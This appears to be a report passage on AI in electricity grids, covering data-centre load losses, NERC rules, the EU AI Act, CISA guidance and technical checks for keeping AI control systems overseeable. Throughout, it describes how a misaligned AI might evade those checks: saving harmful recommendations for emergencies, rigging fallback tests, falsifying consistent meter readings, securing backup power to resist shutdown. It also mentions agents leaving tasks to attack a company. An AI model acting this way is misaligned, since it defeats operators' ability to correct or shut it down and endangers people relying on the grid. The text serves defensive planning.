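Disconnecting several gigawatts of demand at once can disturb the grid, as American operators know from events in which data centres disconnected without instruction. On 10 July 2024, a faulty line in Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes NERC's finding that the customers' own equipment had disconnected them. Most of this demand did not return for hours, partly because staff had to reconnect sites by hand.

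A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage. In February 2025 another 1,500 MW of demand dropped off in the same part of the grid, and the July 2026 event was more than twice as large.

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes how a conductor pulled free from its fitting that morning and protection relays correctly isolated the damaged line. But 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected within half a minute, which raised the voltage and caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. Together, these figures slightly exceed the overall drop of about 3,800 MW that PJM measured. Similar feedback brought down Spain's grid in 2025, but that grid was losing power stations rather than customers with their own backup supplies. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability from the Virginia event.

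The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, well short of a dangerous level. Automatic devices and operators brought the voltage down, and PJM reduced generation enough to bring its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who might need to disconnect data centres quickly. Disconnecting them in stages while lowering generation would work better still.

Faults and cautiously configured equipment caused these events, and no AI decided to leave the grid. But the events suggest that an AI controlling computing or backup power at many data centres could influence the grid without having a role in a control room. ServerNews mentions a warning from Chinese security specialists that attackers could use cloud data centres in this way. Such an AI could cause a disturbance but would struggle to gain leverage from it, because suddenly disconnecting data centres doesn't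 by itself cut off anyone else, and operators could identify the sites responsible and keep them disconnected.

### What NERC asked for in May 2026

NERC had studied many of these losses since 2022, on both the eastern and Texas grids, and planning studies had predicted none of them, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC reviewed 33,282 MW of operating data centres. Grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of that demand would behave in a disturbance.

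On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about what it calls computational loads. These include AI data centres, ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions for the organisations that plan and run the grid:

1. Planners should specify the technical data they need from each site, including how its protection and backup power work, and transmission owners should put this into their connection requirements.
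2. Planners should study how much computational load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable, and which faults could make many sites disconnect together.
3. Planning coordinators should require a new review when a site grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use.
4. Transmission owners should test sites before they enter service, where possible at full load and with no load.
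5. Planners and transmission owners should make sure that ordinary, correctly cleared faults do not cut off computational loads, and work with customers to help their equipment stay connected.
6. Transmission owners should install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Operators should set up direct communication with the sites and send them instructions when necessary to prevent an emergency.

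NERC called these actions essential but did not make them mandatory. The organisations had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty for not taking the actions. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that the guidance should reflect the limits of data-centre equipment and not single out one industry.

In July FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory reliability standards by the end of 2026, and POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* notes that the order could make data centres directly accountable for the first time. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the drafts passed their final ballot in October and cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC,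 PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM does not expect rules on how well data centres must tolerate voltage dips until 2027.

### Electricity as a lever for AI safety

Some people concerned about AI safety want governments to use electricity as one way to oversee AI. A data centre that needs hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide or move. It needs land, transformers, high-voltage lines and permission to connect, so authorities can ask what it is for and set conditions before it opens. NERC's list of data already includes whether a site will train AI models, run finished ones or mine cryptocurrency. These details are meant for predicting electrical behaviour, but they would also help an authority find out where powerful AI systems run.

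People can also cut an AI's electricity without its cooperation. A misaligned AI might defeat its monitoring software and still lose power when a crew opens a breaker. Before it could safely defy its operators, it would have to secure fuel, backup equipment and cooperative staff, and these preparations would give people more time to notice that something was wrong.

Some computing already has a lower priority for electricity. Hydro-Québec's tariff for cryptocurrency miners lets the utility make them cut their demand to 5 per cent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

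The power to shut down an AI by cutting electricity to data centres has serious weaknesses. A data centre with full fuel tanks would keep running for days after the utility disconnected it, and one with its own gas plant perhaps for weeks, so people would have to stop the backup supply too. A national regulator couldn't shut down copies in other countries. Governments could also misuse this power, for example to silence critics.

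Electricity rules would also miss small installations. A server with eight powerful AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kW. Leaving aside cooling, a site could hold 5,000 of these servers before reaching the 75 MW threshold in Texas. That is too few to train the largest models, but plenty to run many copies of a trained one.

Cutting power to a large site could harm people unconnected to the AI, because the same building may run software for hospitals, banks or emergency services. Authorities would need to know this in advance, and they would hesitate to disconnect a site that many people relied on. If the AI that dispatched the grid ran there too, grid operators would have to be ready to work without it before anyone cut the power.

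## Which rules and technical limits let people take control back?

To take control back from an AI, people need the authority to overrule it and a grid that still works afterwards. Binding rules in North America and Europe already give trained staff that authority, although few of these rules deal with AI. Governments mostly offer advice, not binding rules, on keeping the grid working afterwards, so that depends on how each company builds and tests its systems.

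### Certified staff and their authority

In North America, the people who operate the transmission grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate and maintain it through regular training. European rules also require training and certification. Under NERC's standards, the system operator must keep its area reliable, either by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions. A company that receives an instruction must follow it unless doing so would be physically impossible, illegal, or dangerous to people or equipment. The maximum US penalty for breaking a standard is more than $1 million per violation per day.

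NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel. An AI isn't personnel, so a power station might have no duty to obey an order from an AI alone. Station staff who doubted an order could phone the control room to ask whether a person had approved it. But many dispatch orders already arrive as electronic signals, which a station's controls follow without anyone checking them first.

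NERC also wrote its cybersecurity standards with human staff in mind. Companies must check the identity and criminal record of people with access to important control systems, and cut off that access within 24 hours of dismissing someone. These checks make no sense for an AI with the same access. Companies must also record which software runs on these systems and approve any changes. This requirement does cover AI, but knowing a model's version reveals little about what it will do. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a training company's blog post, points out that the standards did not anticipate AI that keeps learning or changes often.

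The standards apply to companies that use AI but set no specific conditions for the AI itself. For example, a company must assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes, but it may decide how much of that work to give to an AI.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. Such a system must keep logs, and a competent person must oversee it. That person must be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias.

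These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply to most systems already on the market by then only after their design changes significantly.

It isn't clear whether an AI that dispatches power stations counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover dispatch. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A water-pressure monitor fits that description better than dispatch software, so a company could argue that the AI with the most influence over supply falls outside the high-risk rules.

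Even where the Act applies, it does not require grid companies to practise running without their AI, so an operator with a working stop button could still hesitate to press it.

### Advice from NERC and security agencies

NERC published an advisory white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024 and does not appear to have replaced it or turned it into a standard. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry* (2026) concerns data centres as users of electricity and does not cover AI as an operator.

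According to the American Public Power Association, NERC surveyed and interviewed people in the industry and found that control rooms were already using AI. It therefore saw little point in debating whether they should, and suggested questions to ask before introducing a tool. NERC was most concerned with how operators and software work together, and warned that new technologies had often failed at first because too few people had thought about this. A tool meant to free operators' attention would not help if it also brought more distractions.

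The white paper covers only what NERC calls narrow AI, which works only in the situations its developers trained it for. NERC puts generative models such as GPT in this category. That description fits a solar forecasting program but hardly fits agents like the OpenAI ones that left their assigned tasks to attack Hugging Face.

The most detailed advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It sets out four principles for companies that run critical infrastructure:

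1. Understand AI, including its risks and the skills staff may lose by relying on it.
2. Consider whether a particular task needs AI at all, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibility for each system.
4. Build in oversight and ways for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations.

In nonbinding guidance, CISA and its partners say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. The agencies list risks such as attackers who manipulate the AI, poor data, invented answers and overreliance. They don't list an AI that hides its aims, though much of their advice would still help against one.

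### Inventories in New York and Connecticut

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. The order covers gas, water and electricity (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The first reports were due within 60 days, around 16 November. The utility National Grid promised to provide its inventory (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*), but there seem to be no press accounts of any filing yet.

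The order makes reporting mandatory but does not limit what utilities may do with AI. The commission will use the reports to decide what rules it needs. Its staff described a possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk.

Connecticut is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI. They cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they asked in their petition for details of each AI system, its suppliers and the level of human oversight. The petition places no duty on the utilities unless the regulator acts.

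A good inventory of AI systems would help people take control back, since they can't remove an AI without knowing where it is. If the inventory listed each system's underlying model, regulators could also see how many utilities relied on copies of the same one. New York's reports will distinguish broad types such as machine learning and generative AI, which may not be detailed enough to identify shared models.

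### Limits the AI cannot change

Technical limits work even if nobody suspects the AI. But a misaligned AI may look for ways around a limit, whereas an AI that is making a mistake would hit the limit only by chance.

**Relays and safety systems** give the strongest protection when their settings can be changed only on site. Some safety controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes, but it works only if staff use it. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where staff had reportedly left the key in the position that allowed changes. The intruders' program caused a fault that shut down the plant.

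Sending crews to update relays in person slows maintenance. If one crew needed a day per substation, a company with 400 substations and 50 crews would need eight working days to update them all. Utilities might put off changes and keep settings that no longer suit the grid, as some Spanish plants had in 2025. The main weakness is that a misaligned AI could still cause an outage by creating conditions in which correctly set relays disconnect customers or power stations.

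A one-way data link out of the control network would stop an AI from sending commands back through it. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which data leaves the control network but the AI has no lasting access to that network. Staff must then carry out each recommendation themselves, so the company loses the savings from closed-loop control. Leonard Wills, a reliability specialist at a company that runs power stations, also thinks AI that only reads data or supports decisions is generally less risky than AI with active control (Wills, in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*). But the AI could still mislead the people who read its advice.

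**Hard limits on commands** suit an AI that needs closed-loop authority. A simple program between the AI and the equipment rejects any command that goes too far. Suppose it allows each copy of an AI to change power stations' total output by 50 MW every five minutes:

**largest change in an hour = 50 MW × 12 intervals × number of copies**

One copy could still change output by 600 MW in an hour, and ten copies in ten control rooms could change it by 6,000 MW. That is twice the loss ENTSO-E uses as its standard test for continental Europe, although operators would have an hour to respond rather than seconds. A second limit could stop each copy after a total change of 150 MW until a person approved more. Ten copies could then change output by only 1,500 MW without approval.

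Such limits would also hold back a well-behaved AI on a day when a storm disabled several power stations, unless an operator lifted them in time. A misaligned AI might ask for exceptions so often that operators got used to granting them. It could also do harm without sending any forbidden command, by leaving power stations' output unchanged while demand rose on a winter morning. To prevent this, conventional software could issue a default schedule and let the AI make only small adjustments to it.

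### When a person approves everything

If operators must confirm every recommendation, they may start approving them by habit. A second program that screens the recommendations may not help much. Suppose 1 in 10,000 recommendations is harmful, and the program flags 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the good ones. Among 10,000 recommendations there will be about 200 false alarms and, on average, one genuine one. The chance that a flagged recommendation is harmful is

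**0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.02 × 9,999) = about 0.5 per cent**

The California ISO receives about 700 outage requests a day. At that rate, reviewers would see 14 false alarms a day and a real one about every two weeks, so they would soon learn that most flags are false. CISA and its partners therefore advise companies to compare an AI's false alarms with the number of real problems.

Companies could require human approval only for the most important decisions, so that people have time to examine them. They could also have reviewers decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. At the California ISO's earlier workload of 40 hours for 700 requests, a 5 per cent sample would take two hours a day. Airport security software adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A utility could test its reviewers in the same way with a few bad recommendations,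 as long as something stopped them from taking effect.

These checks would show whether reviewers were paying attention, but a misaligned AI could save its harmful recommendations for an emergency, when operators have the least time and the most reason to trust it. Random checks on quiet days would reveal little about whether reviewers would catch those recommendations.

### Independent measurements and different models

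An operator can catch false readings by comparing them with a source the AI does not control. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to use other sensors, and even their own senses, to check an AI's output. An inexpensive device plugged into any wall socket can independently measure the grid's frequency.

Power flows are harder to check because they differ from place to place. If meters show 300 MW entering a substation and 180 and 90 MW leaving, at least one reading is wrong, since the substation itself uses very little. But an AI that could alter all three readings could make them agree. To catch this, the company would need a few meters with their own communications, which cost money to install and maintain. Even accurate readings can't show why an AI made a recommendation, and they have limited value if nobody acts on them, as the phone calls to FirstEnergy in 2003 showed.

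Different models in neighbouring control rooms would make correlated defection less likely. The four models in NRT-Bench rarely failed on the same attack, but models from different companies may still share training data or methods. Reliability engineers use a simple approximation for two components that can fail from a shared cause:

**P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²**

Two models each have a chance *p* of failing in a year, and β is the share of failures with a common cause. If *p* is 1 in 100 and the failures are independent, the chance that both models fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the chance rises to about 1 in 925. Even a small share of common-cause failures could therefore remove most of the benefit of using two models. Nobody has a good estimate of β for misaligned AI, because researchers have no record of real defections to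 count.

Using different models in different control rooms costs more, since each model needs its own tests and trained staff. It also makes it more likely that at least one control room has a bad model, but less likely that all of them do. That is probably a good trade for a grid, because a region in trouble can get power and advice from neighbours that are still working.

### Switching the AI off and working without it

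CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They suggest setting performance thresholds in advance, below which a company stops using the AI. Contracts with suppliers should let the operator decide when to disable AI features. The agencies also recommend logging an AI's actions under a separate identity, which would make it easier to see what it did. If the AI's access rights were separate too, technicians could withdraw them without locking out staff.

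A performance threshold works best against an AI that makes mistakes, because a misaligned AI might perform well for years and never cross it. Testing the fallback is more useful against a misaligned AI, because even if the AI is dishonest, the test shows whether the grid can run without it. The conventional software should already be running alongside the AI with current data, so that operators don't have to start it during an emergency.

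Suppose an AI saves a company $50,000 a day, and operators switch it off one day a month as a test. The tests would cost $600,000 a year in lost savings, plus the cost of maintaining the older software. A one-day blackout for about 4,200 people would also cost $600,000, at GovAI's rate of $143 per person per day.

The main weakness of testing whether the older software can run the grid is that the AI may have influenced the test conditions. If the AI expected a test, it could leave the grid with an awkward schedule so that the older software performed badly and people concluded they needed the AI. Unannounced tests would make this harder. The older software might also rely on a map of the grid that the AI had edited, so switching to it would not remove the AI's influence.

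Manual drills help operators keep their manual skills and prepare them for a case in which they can trust neither the AI nor the other software. If a company gave 60 operators two extra days of drills a year, it would have to cover 120 shifts, which would cost $120,000 at $1,000 a shift. A drill usually has a planned scenario and a known end, but a misaligned AI could change its behaviour in response to the operators. To simulate this, one team could play the AI during the drill, and the company could write the exercise without using the real AI.

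### The risk of moving too slowly

Every limit described here makes AI slower or more expensive to use, which could also cause harm. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the American grid needs AI's help. Supply interruptions have increased over the past decade, and crowded transmission lines add more than $20 billion a year to costs because operators must use more expensive power stations. Yet in an IEA survey, only 23 per cent of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as demand forecasting, while 70 per cent used it for planning and managing equipment.

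Grids are also becoming harder for people to run, partly because large new customers such as data centres can change their demand abruptly, as Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* notes. In 2022 CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group whose subjects included data overload and growing mental strain on operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) argues for tools that help operators make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments.

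A simple comparison treats AI as worth using, as far as blackouts are concerned, if

**a × H₁ > b × H₂**

where *a* is the amount by which AI lowers the yearly chance of an ordinary blackout, *H₁* is the cost of that blackout, *b* is the yearly chance that the AI causes one, and *H₂* is the cost of that. If AI lowered the chance of a $29 billion blackout by one percentage point, it would save $290 million a year on average. If a blackout caused by a misaligned AI would cost $100 billion, because people needed a week to recover, the AI would be worth using only if it caused one less often than about once in 345 years. Nobody can measure *a* or *b* well, since large blackouts are rare and AI has not been in control rooms for long.

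The limits could lower both *b* and *H₂* without removing most of the benefit. Most uses CSIS recommends, such as better forecasts and faster studies of new connections, don't need authority over equipment. CSIS also wants human oversight of critical decisions, backup systems and thorough testing, so its disagreement with more cautious people is mainly about speed.

CSIS also suggests that AI use local weather to estimate how much power a transmission line can safely carry. Utilities usually give a line a fixed, cautious rating, but it can carry more in cool or windy weather. This proposal needs more care because if the AI overestimated the limit, by mistake or on purpose, operators could lose their safety margin without noticing, as in the three-line example. A utility could still get much of the benefit by capping how far the AI may raise each rating and comparing its estimates with readings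 from sensors on a few lines.

The case for AI is weaker where ordinary automation would do the same job. In Spain in 2025, a conventional controller that switched the shunt reactors based on local voltage could have acted faster than operators switching them by hand, and it would have had no goals of its own.
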